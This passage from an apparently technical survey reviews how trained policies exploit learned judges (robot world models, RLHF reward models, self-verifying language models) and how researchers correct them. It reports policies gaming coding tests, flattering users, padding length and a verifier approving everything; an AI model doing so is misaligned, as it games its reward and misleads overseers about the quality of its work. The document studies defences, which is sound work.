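Successes rose from 46 to 72 out of 90 on the Franka, and from 14 to 26 on the Piper, a less precise arm.

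However, these figures are not evidence for correcting the simulator, because the researchers left out co-evolution on the real arms for efficiency, according to the appendix to *WoVR*. Instead, they recorded the original policy at several stages of its initial training, which gave them a wider variety of movements, and then kept the world model frozen. The real trials therefore show what a well-built frozen world model can do when its training data are varied.

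The separate effect of co-evolution comes from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that also served as ground truth for *HaWMPO*. Average success rates over two of its sets of tasks, in per cent, were:

| Data used to train the world model | Success |
|---|---|
| None (the policy before training in a world model) | 50.0 |
| 1,500 runs by the original policy | 75.8 |
| 2,500 runs by the original policy | 77.5 |
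| 1,500 runs by the original policy and 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5 |

The last two rows use the same amount of data. A thousand more runs by the original policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand runs by the improved policy added 6.7. Most of the benefit therefore came from collecting the data with the improved policy, and only a little from having more data. However, training with the frozen world model had already produced most of the total improvement. Starting every imagined run from the beginning of the task, instead of near the likely failure, lowered the score by 2.8 points.

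In the learning curves from before the update, the policy's success rate inside the world model could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. The two rates were closer together after the update, which may explain why the new data helped.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether real trials are better used to improve the judge or to train the policy directly, which the experiments with the transferability approach had left open. With 2,500 runs for each set of tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning in LIBERO raised the average success rate over four sets from 40.5% to 44.6%. Using the same number of runs to train and refine a world model raised it to 69.5%. Bongard and Lipson's comparison of 20 trials with 600 also suggests that trials are better used to improve the judge. A world model fitted to a real run can generate any number of imagined runs for training the policy,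 whereas direct training uses the real run only once.

### Correction in rounds

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found a problem similar to the jumping box. Their system, RP1, is a network trained inside frozen world models. It improves a planned series of movements by checking the predicted outcome several times before acting. In one task, a simulated arm had to move a cube to a target position. When the gripper missed the cube, the world model sometimes predicted that the cube had attached to the arm anyway. Improving the planner could only have made it better at exploiting this error.

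To correct the model, Sommer and Schilling ran the trained planner in the simulated environment for 3,600 episodes, mixed the recordings half and half with the original data, adjusted the world model and retrained the planner. They tried this with two world models, LeWM and PLDM. The arm scores 56% by doing nothing, so the table also gives the share of the remaining 44 points that the planner earned:

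| World model | Success before | Success after | Share earned before | Share earned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds of correction on each model and reported the round that scored higher on separate validation tasks. LeWM scored 93.0% after the first round and 92.75% after the second. PLDM scored 83.25% after the first and 90.33% after the second, so stopping after one round would have missed most of the benefit. False grasps became much less common with LeWM, but the planner could still exploit the model, and Sommer and Schilling do not say when this happens. They did not try adding the same amount of data from other sources, and RP1 has not been tested on a real robot.

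### Why an exploit is worth running

A policy that has learned an exploit repeats the behaviour that the judge gets wrong, so it shows the flaw in the first trial. In the earlier example of a rare flaw, one candidate in 1,000 had a worthless feature that added 10 to its score. An engineer who tested random candidates instead would need 1,000 trials on average to see it once, which would take about eight hours at the 29 seconds per trial that Floreano and Mondada needed for their Khepera.

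Even when random data include the flaw, correcting it only slightly reduces the error that training minimizes. Suppose the judge's other errors have an average square of 1, and the flaw produces a squared error of 100 in one of every 1,000 random trials. The flaw then raises the average squared error only from 1 to 1.1. If exploits make up a fifth of the data, roughly the share that Amigo and colleagues added, the average becomes 21. The flaw is then by far the largest source of error, so training concentrates on correcting it.

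The correction can also change the policy, because when the top-scoring behaviour fails on the real robot, its score drops and it no longer ranks first. Learning that a mediocre gait is slightly worse than predicted would make no difference, because the policy would not have chosen it.

However, testing the policy's favourite behaviour exposes behaviour that the judge overrates but doesn't test good behaviour that the judge underrates. Mouret and colleagues' method missed some of the best real gaits for this reason. Bongard and Lipson's disagreement tests can find errors in either direction, but they miss any error that all the candidate models share, such as assuming that legs never bend. Testing the favourite behaviour can expose a shared error if the policy has learned to exploit it. An engineer with enough robot time could sensibly run both kinds of trial.

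Several rounds of correction may be needed before the benefit shows. Suppose the judge has ten flaws, each found in one candidate in 1,000, and each round removes one of them. At first, a search through 1,000 candidates will almost certainly find at least one flaw. After nine rounds, one flaw remains, and the chance of finding it is still 63%. In practice, one correction may fix several related flaws, or it may fix only the exact case in the recording, so that a slight variation of the exploit still works.

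A correction can also undo earlier ones. If the engineer fits the simulator only to the latest trials, it may become less accurate on older ones, and the policy can then return to an old exploit. All the methods here that retrain on trials from successive rounds reduce this risk by also using older data. Bongard and Lipson require their models to fit every past test, while the G1 and RP1 world models are trained on a mixture of old and new recordings.

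### What each round costs

The number of trials needed depends heavily on the kind of simulator. Bongard and Lipson's simulator had the laws of motion built in and only 17 numbers to adjust, so 20 trials were enough to produce controllers that transferred, even though most of the simulator's masses were still wrong. A video model has to learn from recordings that boxes stay where they are until something touches them, and the G1 needed 4.4 hours of data for a single task. But a video model can also represent errors that nobody thought to give a parameter.

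Sommer and Schilling could run each round quickly because their robot was simulated. If every episode ran to its time limit, the 3,600 episodes in one round would contain 450,000 steps. At ten steps a second, the rate at which the G1's policy issues commands, a real robot would need 12.5 hours to carry them out, plus the time to put the cube back.

After each round of recording on the G1, the team also had to retrain a large network on the enlarged dataset and run more reinforcement learning to look for new exploits. People had to label which frames counted as progress. Christiano and colleagues had a similar labeling burden, since they kept collecting preference labels as their policy changed.

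The engineer also takes a physical risk by deliberately running a policy whose results the simulator predicts badly. The G1's policy could change each joint's target by at most 0.02 radians per step, or about 11 degrees a second, which limited how violently an exploit could move the robot. A policy for running or jumping could not work under that limit, so on robots that run or jump, the exploits that most need testing are also the most likely to break the robot.

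## Retraining reward models on the policy's own outputs

A language model can write a terrible answer without breaking anything, so engineers can let it exploit a reward model as often as they like. The main expense is judging whether each answer is good. Otherwise, the remedy is the same as for simulators. Engineers collect the policy's current outputs, label them, refit the reward model and train the policy again.

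### When the labels stop too early

Christiano and colleagues tested this remedy by running one variation of their experiment without it. The reward model received all its comparisons at the start, when the policy had little training. For the Atari games, a program supplied 5,500 comparisons by choosing whichever clip earned more points. Policies trained this way did badly. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what makes a good game from the early clips.

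In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a policy and a reward model together on nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons, 6,300 of which arrived during training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new policy against it from scratch. This reward model had learned from clips of a skilled player as well as a beginner, so it should have made the task easier. But the new policy never played significantly better than the jointly trained one, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it played much worse, with the predicted reward climbing while the game score collapsed.

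So a reward model can guide one policy to success and still be easy for the next one to exploit. The labels had presumably corrected the errors that the first policy encountered, but the second policy behaved differently and encountered others. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback had stopped. With continuing feedback, the game score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily.

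Selecting data by how much models disagree helped Bongard and Lipson's robots, but it did not help much in choosing which clips to label for reward models. Christiano and colleagues found that it worsened performance on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement over random choice. Random clips of the current policy may be informative enough, because an exploit that has become common will appear in many of them.

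Fresh labels can also add errors. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, human labels gave clearly worse results than labels a program generated from the game score. Some labellers preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the policy then got stuck repeating those movements.

### Four rounds of retraining

Developers of language models usually collect feedback in rounds, a procedure called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this procedure with small models, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model picked the better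 response in each pair, and a new reward model was trained on the results. A policy was then trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings eight times.

The researchers compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Pool all rounds; use only the latest; take a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling was best |
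| Reward model | Use the latest; average the scores of all so far; take their minimum; average their parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | Return to the original; continue from the last; start partway between | Returning to the original was most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, and it ended up below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at such distances with all three ways of handling the comparisons. One version used only the latest 1,000 comparisons and returned to the original policy, so it had the same number of labels and the same starting point as the first round. But its comparisons came from a policy that had already trained against a reward model. The improvement therefore came from where the data were collected, as it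 mostly did in *WoVR*'s experiment with a world model. However, the version that used only the latest comparisons had just four runs.

Pooling comparisons across rounds then added a further benefit, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, four times as many as the others, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. Combining the old reward models was a poor substitute for pooling at the smaller size, but at 160 million parameters, taking the mean or minimum of their scores worked nearly as well.

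The choice of starting policy mattered because damage carried over. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy still produces, and long training had made its responses less varied. A better reward model then had few good responses to reward. The compromise was to start from parameters partway between the last round's starting point and its result:

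$$\theta^{\text{start}}_k = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

Here $\theta_{k-1}$ is the policy's parameters after round $k-1$, and $\eta$ sets how much of that round's training to keep. This version improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but it could not correct the worst runs. Returning to the original policy avoids this problem but discards everything the policy has learned, so only the reward model retains what was learned in earlier rounds.

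Most methods gained little after the third round. Gao and colleagues' untested formula, in which the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of stages, predicts a similar slowdown. The second stage adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. But the formula assumes that each stage starts with the policy from the previous one, and that approach worked worst here. Wolf and colleagues' rounds often ran well past the point where quality peaked, and stopping each one earlier might have made it safer to keep training the same policy.

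Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every combination of choices. The average scores of the reward model and the gold model moved closer together, but Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores, which moved apart again in every round once the policy had changed enough.

### Why retraining may never settle

Each reward model shapes a policy, and that policy's responses become the next reward model's training data. Ideally, the process would reach a reward model that retraining on its own policy's responses leaves unchanged. Wolf and colleagues connect this to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the thing they predict. A theorem from that field guarantees steady convergence if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. In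 the usual form of the result, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

$$\frac{sL}{m}$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the responses react to the reward model, $L$ how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and $m$ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The process converges if this number is below 1.

Reinforcement learning tends to make $s$ very large. For example, Wolf and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.0001. With that weight, the earlier formula for the best policy implies that raising one response's score by a thousandth of a point would multiply its relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Actual training stops long before it reaches that policy, but a tiny change in the reward model can still lead training to a different policy. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining converges, though it still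 might.

### Updating the judge at every step

If small changes can open new exploits, updating the reward model more often might help. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated a reward model at every training step, using mathematics problems with known answers. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and took the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input. They had first trained it on 58,700 solutions whose correctness a rule-based checker and a language model agreed on.

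The updates depend on the rule-based checker's acceptances being more reliable than its rejections. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, a precision of 96%. But it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct solutions, or 63%, because it could not parse many unusual formats. A rejection is therefore not reliable evidence that a solution is wrong.

At each step, the policy writes 16 solutions to a question, the reward model scores them, and the policy is updated as usual. The checker then picks a solution it accepts, and a helper model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If the checker accepts the rewrite, the helper tries again. Finally, the reward model learns to score the original above the rewrite, using the same loss as for human comparisons.

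After training, average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems was as follows, in per cent:

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| The rule-based checker alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| The reward model, frozen | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| The reward model, updated at every step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The table averages the five published scores. For Qwen with the frozen reward model, this average differs from the 38.9 that Hong and colleagues print. By either figure, training against the frozen reward model left both policies worse than before. Qwen's collapse began around step 120, when the reward jumped to nearly 1 and test accuracy fell. When the reward model was updated, the average reward stayed near 0.5.

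The reward model's test-set accuracy on ordinary solutions stayed close to 89.7% throughout retraining. A routine accuracy check would therefore not have distinguished the updated model from the version the policy exploited.

It is less obvious why the updates worked, because the wrong examples are all rewrites of correct solutions and never include the policy's exploits. One plausible reason is that the two solutions in each pair share most of their wording but differ in the answer. A stock phrase in both solutions cannot help the reward model tell them apart, so the model has to keep relying on the answer. The experiment does not test this explanation. The updates also skip any question for which the checker accepts none of the 16 solutions, and on questions that hard, an exploit has the fewest correct solutions to compete with.

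*Cooper* gained only half a point over training on the checker alone, which could be chance. An engineer who already has the answers and the checker could train on the checker's verdicts and get nearly the same result. The paper is stronger evidence that a steady supply of correct verdicts protects a learned judge from exploitation than that adding a learned judge is worthwhile.

### Searching for exploits on purpose

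An engineer can also look for a reward model's errors before training the real policy. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to attack a reward model, with a second reward model as the reference. If $R_1$ is the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the reference, the attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

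Here $T$ is the average score of ordinary responses to the prompt, and $C$ is a constant that makes the second case always worse than the first. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. With $\lambda$ at 10, a response that the target scores at 1 and the reference at −2 earns a reward of 21, while one that they score at 3 and 1 earns −7. This rewards the attacker for responses that the target scores above average and the reference scores very low.

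It found them in leading reward models of the time. A model with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, one with 70 billion to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and one with 340 billion to responses without punctuation. Human annotators agreed that the attacker's response was the worse of the pair in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. Training a policy against the same models for three times the ideal number of steps produced such errors in only 18 to 24% of cases, because many of the policy's responses were still good apart from minor quirks.

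To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary response, labelled the ordinary one as better, and retrained from scratch with about 1,000 of these pairs added. Adding more made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as before, though their best performance rose only slightly. The whole process took 672 hours of GPU time, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

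In the experiment, disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score for the attacker's responses, but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. Disagreement can therefore be useful for detecting gross errors but not for judging quality among normal answers, where penalising it mostly adds noise.

No person labels the new pairs, so the correction is only as good as the reference model. If both models wrongly give a response a score of 3, the attacker's reward is −27. The search therefore avoids errors that the two models share, and the real policy can still find them.

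### Retraining the judge or adding a guard

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, also used an attacker, which they call the Hacker. It trains against a frozen reward model and tries to evade a classifier called the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. The two take turns improving, and a store of old attacks keeps the Auditor from forgetting them. Once this contest ends, a fresh policy trains on the reward

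$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the severity. In a test on high-scoring responses, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma$ at 2, responses with those values would keep 79% and 4% of their reward. The formula needs positive scores, since shrinking a negative score would make an exploit more attractive.

One of their comparisons used the Hacker's outputs to retrain the reward model instead, and then trained a policy against it without the Auditor. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy, the results were:

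| Training | Gave in to a user who wrongly disagreed | Average summary length in tokens | Gamed the tests in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

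Retraining removed less than half of the increase in gamed tests, while the Auditor removed nearly three quarters. The Auditor's advantage more likely comes from having trained against an opponent that kept adapting to it than from acting throughout training, which is how Beigi and colleagues explain it. They describe retraining as a one-time fix, but a retrained reward model also scores every response, and the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains. The Auditor also has a simpler task, since it only has to recognise exploits and need not rank good answers.

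In Wong and colleagues' coding benchmark, by contrast, most policies learned to exploit the flaw despite a classifier that read their internal activity. The Auditor reads the reward model's activity, which training the policy does not alter, although the policy can still change what it writes. The Auditor's protection was also fairly specific, since one trained on flattery or length was only slightly better than chance at detecting exploits in code.

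### Penalties written during training

A guard that stays fixed can only recognise exploits like those it has met. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep adding to theirs while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

$$\text{reward} = R - \lambda\,(h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n)$$

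Here $R$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of penalties currently in force. Each $h$ is 1 if the response shows the behaviour its penalty describes, and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a response that shows three of the penalised behaviours loses 1.5 points.

The system uses two language models. Every five steps, the larger one, the proposer, reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that scored above their group's average, because training is about to make those habits more common. It may add one penalty at a time to a list, with evidence from at least two different prompts. The smaller model, the judge, then checks every new response against the whole list. The system removes penalties that no longer apply to any response.

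The main test was counselling. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote replies to patients, and its reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. On MindEval, a benchmark that scores simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, the results were:

| Training | Best score | Average late in training | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
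| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

The policy with penalties finished above the other policy's best score, so it did better than stopping the other policy's training early would have. Results in creative writing were similar. The language model that graded both benchmarks had also proposed the penalties. Two other models graded the same counselling conversations and also favoured the policy with penalties, by 0.46 and 0.64 points.

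Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" does no harm, and a reward model that scores each reply separately cannot detect repetition across replies. Multi-turn conversations, in which the reward model's input included the policy's earlier replies, did not prevent the decline in variety.

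This kind of penalty has an effect only while some responses avoid the habit, because the algorithm compares each response with the average of its group of 16. If all 16 open with "Okay", each loses the same half point and the comparison doesn't change. The proposer therefore has to detect the habit before it becomes universal. In the counselling run, replies with "Okay" spread at first just as they did without penalties, and declined only after a penalty that explicitly covered them was added to the list.

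### Why the retrained reward model failed

The penalties gave Baldo and colleagues a list of the reward model's weaknesses and thousands of responses that showed them. They used these to retrain the reward model, adding about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the rejected response triggered at least one penalty, while the preferred response triggered none and scored above the 75th percentile under the old reward model.

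A new policy trained against the retrained reward model also exploited it. The benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The proposer, applied to this reward model, found mostly different bad habits. Retraining had barely changed accuracy on held-out human preferences, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%.

The failure occurred partly because no psychologist compared the new replies, so the choice of preferred examples still depended on the old reward model's scores. Suppose that model overrates both stacked questions, which are on the list, and a flattering phrase that is not. A reply that contains the phrase but no stacked questions can then score highly and become the preferred example. Retraining on such examples lowers the score of stacked questions but may raise the score of the phrase. The new data correct the errors the proposer had named but otherwise carry over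 the old reward model's scoring.

The list was also limited to habits that appeared while the first policy trained. As in the earlier example of a judge with ten flaws, a single remaining weakness can be enough for a policy to exploit. Baldo and colleagues conclude that penalties are needed during training because a policy will probably find new exploits after any correction. Their experiment supports this for one round of retraining without new human labels. It provides weaker evidence about repeated rounds with fresh labels, which reduced but did not eliminate overoptimisation in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

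### How much outside truth each method brings in

Wolf and colleagues' full retraining added 1,000 new verdicts each round from the gold model that defined quality in their experiment. Each verdict covers one pair of responses, and the reward model has to generalise to the rest. If people replaced the gold model, they would have to label new pairs every round. This can be inexpensive for simple tasks. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of Atari clips took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Comparing two long answers to a medical question would take much longer and require an expert.

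*Cooper* had far more ground-truth labels for its continuous updates, with almost no extra effort, because an answer written before training can be used to check any number of later solutions. With 10,000 questions, ten passes through them and 16 solutions per question on each pass, the answers could be used to check 1.6 million solutions. This is why the reward model could be updated at every step as the policy changed, and also why the method does not extend to counselling or stories, which have no answer key.

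Dynalize applies its penalties to every response, about 100,000 in a run, but collects no new verdicts from psychologists. The proposer instead supplies a language model's opinion about which habits are bad. That was enough to help, probably because recognising padding is easier than judging a whole conversation, much as Mouret and colleagues argued for simulators. But the opinion can be wrong. The list included penalties for explaining why a technique works and for reassuring patients that an exercise would not be a burden. Some psychologists might want a counsellor to do both, but the method has no step for consulting them.

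When reliable checks exist but take a lot of resources, a small number can still help a great deal if the engineer chooses well what to check. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) combines a verifier that takes few resources with limited use of a stronger one. It recommends using the stronger verifier first on the groups of responses in which the fewest passed the weaker one, because an undetected exploit gains most there. If one response in a group of 16 passes and receives a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, it beats the group's average by 0.94. If 12 pass, each beats the average by only 0.25.

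The second recommendation is to penalize exploits that the stronger verifier catches. If a pass earns $a$ and a failure earns $b$, a caught exploit should earn $2b - a$, which is −1 when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. An exploit that is caught half the time then averages zero, the same as an honest failure. If the engineer only cancelled the reward when the exploit was caught, it would still average 0.5.

This method suppressed exploitation in both settings tested, with policies of 3 and 4 billion parameters. Each test began after exploits had appeared and lasted only 40 training steps, so it is unknown whether the exploits would have returned with more training. The main measures also did not capture a drift in response length.

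## Policies and verifiers that train each other

Even a few reliable verdicts can correct a judge, but some training methods use almost none. In these methods, the policy's outputs train the verifier and the verifier's scores train the policy, and often one network is both policy and verifier. Such systems are attractive because they need few or no human labels, so they could in principle work on any task. Researchers in evolutionary computation have trained pairs of populations against each other since 1990 and have described several ways this goes wrong.

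### Populations that test each other

In 1990 Hillis evolved sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. He tested them on a second evolving population of lists instead of random ones, and rewarded each list for making the networks fail. According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021), this coevolution improved the results significantly, and many others took up the idea.

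In such a system, an individual's score depends on its current opponents. A list that defeats 80% of today's networks may defeat none of next month's, so the scores don't show whether either population is getting better.

Joint training can cycle. Suppose two populations play rock-paper-scissors and the first plays mostly rock. Paper spreads in the second population, then scissors in the first, then rock in the second, and so on. Each change beats the other population's current strategy, but neither population ends up stronger. A policy goes through a similar cycle when it returns to an old exploit after a later correction to its judge.

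The usual remedy is an archive. The Hall of Fame, which Rosin and Belew introduced in 1997, stores the best member of every generation, and later generations play against these stored members as well as their contemporaries. Against an archive with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors, a player who always chooses scissors has no advantage. The archive grows with every generation, so later archive methods keep only members that add something new. Ficici and Pollack, in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, store what the search has found as a mixture of strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the ideal mixture plays each move a third of the time, and no opponent can beat it on average.

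Disengagement occurs when one side wins so completely that selection stops. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, demonstrated it with two populations of 25 strings, each string starting as 100 zeros. Each string played five random opponents from the other population, and the string with more ones won. Mutation favoured one population, where it set a bit to 1 three quarters of the time, compared with half the time in the other.

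In one run, the favoured population pulled so far ahead that the two disengaged for about 250 generations. All its members had perfect scores and all members of the other population had zero, so the scores gave no basis for selecting better strings over worse ones. Both populations, including the favoured one, got worse as they drifted back towards the levels that mutation alone produces, about 75 ones for the favoured population and 50 for the other.

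Group-based training of language models can stall for the same reason. If a verifier independently accepts a share $p$ of the policy's responses, the chance that all 16 responses in a group get the same verdict is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

This is about 1 in 33,000 when $p$ is 50%, but 44% when $p$ is 95% and 85% when it is 99%. In those groups every response's score equals the average, and the policy learns nothing from the verdicts.

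Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy was to stop rewarding the favoured population, which they call parasites, for winning every time. A parasite's fitness became

$$f(x, v) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2}$$

where $x$ is its number of wins relative to the best parasite's and $v$, the virulence, is between 0.5 and 1. With $v = 1$, the parasite that wins most has the highest fitness. With $v = 0.75$, a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one has a fitness of 1, while the best one has 0.89. When they repeated the run with the same random numbers but lowered $v$ to 0.75 at generation 250, the long disengagement did not happen. Lowering $v$ too far kept the populations engaged at a mediocre level. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) adjusts $v$ automatically, which proved more efficient than fixed values on sorting networks and mazes.

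A third problem is the mediocre stable state, in which the populations stop improving although much better solutions exist. Cartlidge and Bullock built a matching game in which a string did best as an all-rounder, but populations tended to chase each other from mostly ones to mostly zeros and back. A common remedy for this cycling is to split the point for beating an opponent among everyone who beats it, which rewards rare skills. But the populations can then settle into a mediocre stable state made up of groups of specialists, each able to beat only some of the opposition, with no good all-rounder among them.

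All these systems decided each contest by a fixed rule that didn't depend on either population, such as whether a list is in order or which string has more ones. When the verifier is a language model, the model's judgment decides the contest, and training can change that judgment.

### A verifier that becomes more lenient

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model as both policy and verifier. The task was to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and avoiding the word "travel". Another language model had turned each instruction into a checklist beforehand. The model being trained wrote responses, then judged whether each one met each checklist item. Its reward depended on the share of items it had marked as met.

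A program can check requirements like these exactly, so the researchers could compare the model's verdicts with the truth. On IFEval, a benchmark of 541 such prompts, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues attribute the drop to "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier approves nearly everything.

The shared parameters make this possible. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes response $y$, and $r_\theta(y)$ the score the same model gives it. The average reward changes with the parameters in two ways:

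$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r_\theta(y) = \sum_y r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)$$

The first term makes high-scoring responses more common. The second raises the scores of responses the model already writes, and it would be zero if the verifier were a separate model. Suppose the model meets 60% of requirements and always judges correctly whether it has met them, so its reward is 0.6. It can raise this to 0.7 either by meeting 70% of the requirements or by approving a quarter of its failures. Approving everything would raise its reward to 1 without improving the responses.

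The second cause Dash and colleagues give is that the verifier shares the policy's blind spots. Another of their experiments helps to separate the two causes. With a frozen copy of the original model as the verifier, accuracy was almost unchanged after 200 steps, at 73.8%. Shared blind spots could explain why the policy learned nothing from its copy, but they don't seem enough to explain a 19-point fall. The fall more likely came from letting training change the verifier, although the two runs differed in length.

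A separate verifier can be useful even if it is quite lenient. In a test on the original policy's responses, GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, marked about 29% of unmet requirements as met. Training against it for 500 steps raised accuracy to 85.0%, compared with 88.9% for training against the exact program.

To stabilise the shared model, Dash and colleagues had it judge each item several times and trained it to reproduce known verdicts on a set of labelled examples. They also added replayed examples, which are the policy's recent responses labelled by the model's own votes. With eight votes, at least six approvals made a positive example and three or fewer a negative one. Finally, a penalty discouraged approvals of disputed items in responses that had failed overall. After 100 steps, accuracy on IFEval was:

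| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, weak penalty | 75.6% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, three votes | 76.3% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, eight votes | 77.0% |

The order is plausible, but with 541 prompts each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the differences between successive results could be due to chance. The runs show that a self-verifying model can improve a little, but they were only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so they don't show whether the model would still be stable at step 400. The best run gained about three points, compared with eleven using the large separate verifier. The method also relies on labelled examples as an outside source of truth, although it needs no new ones during training.

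### Collapse despite correct labels

Joint training can collapse even when every verdict is checked against a correct label. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs, scoring each for how likely it was to be correct. Test cases determined which programs were correct, and the rewards for both roles depended on those tests. The verifier therefore couldn't gain by being lenient, but the researchers still had to prevent two other kinds of collapse.

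A verifier can hedge by giving every program a middling score. Let $v$ be its score, from 0 to 1, and let $y$ be 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. If the reward for each program is $1 - |v - y|$, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. A verifier that is 60% sure a program is correct would earn 0.6 on average by scoring it 1, which is only slightly better than hedging, and it would earn nothing 40% of the time. Singh and colleagues therefore rewarded the verifier only when its score was within 0.2 of the truth. A score of 0.5 then earns nothing, while a score of 1 still earns 0.6 on average.

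In the second collapse, the policy writes empty or obviously wrong programs because they are easy to judge. If both programs in a pair are empty, the verifier can score them 0 and get full reward. The policy earns nothing for them, but both roles share one set of parameters, and training adds their rewards together. If the two rewards count equally, a model that solves 25% of problems and earns 0.7 as a verifier gets a total of 0.95, while one that writes only empty programs and judges them perfectly gets 1. The second model is in a mediocre stable state, even though all its verdicts are correct. Training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program solved this problem.

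With both safeguards, the jointly trained model solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems at the first attempt, depending on the benchmark, than one trained only to write programs. It improved even though it wrote four programs per problem during training instead of eight, with the rest of the budget going to verification.

Singh and colleagues also tried training the verifier on programs that the original model had written in advance. The jointly trained version did better on all three benchmarks. As with world models and reward models, data from the current policy were more useful than data from an old one.

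### Which tasks enter training

A policy can also avoid learning if it controls the questions. In self-play, a model acts as both a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that answers them. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which part of this loop most needs ground truth from outside the loop. Their proposer wrote short Python programs, and the solver had to predict what each program would print.

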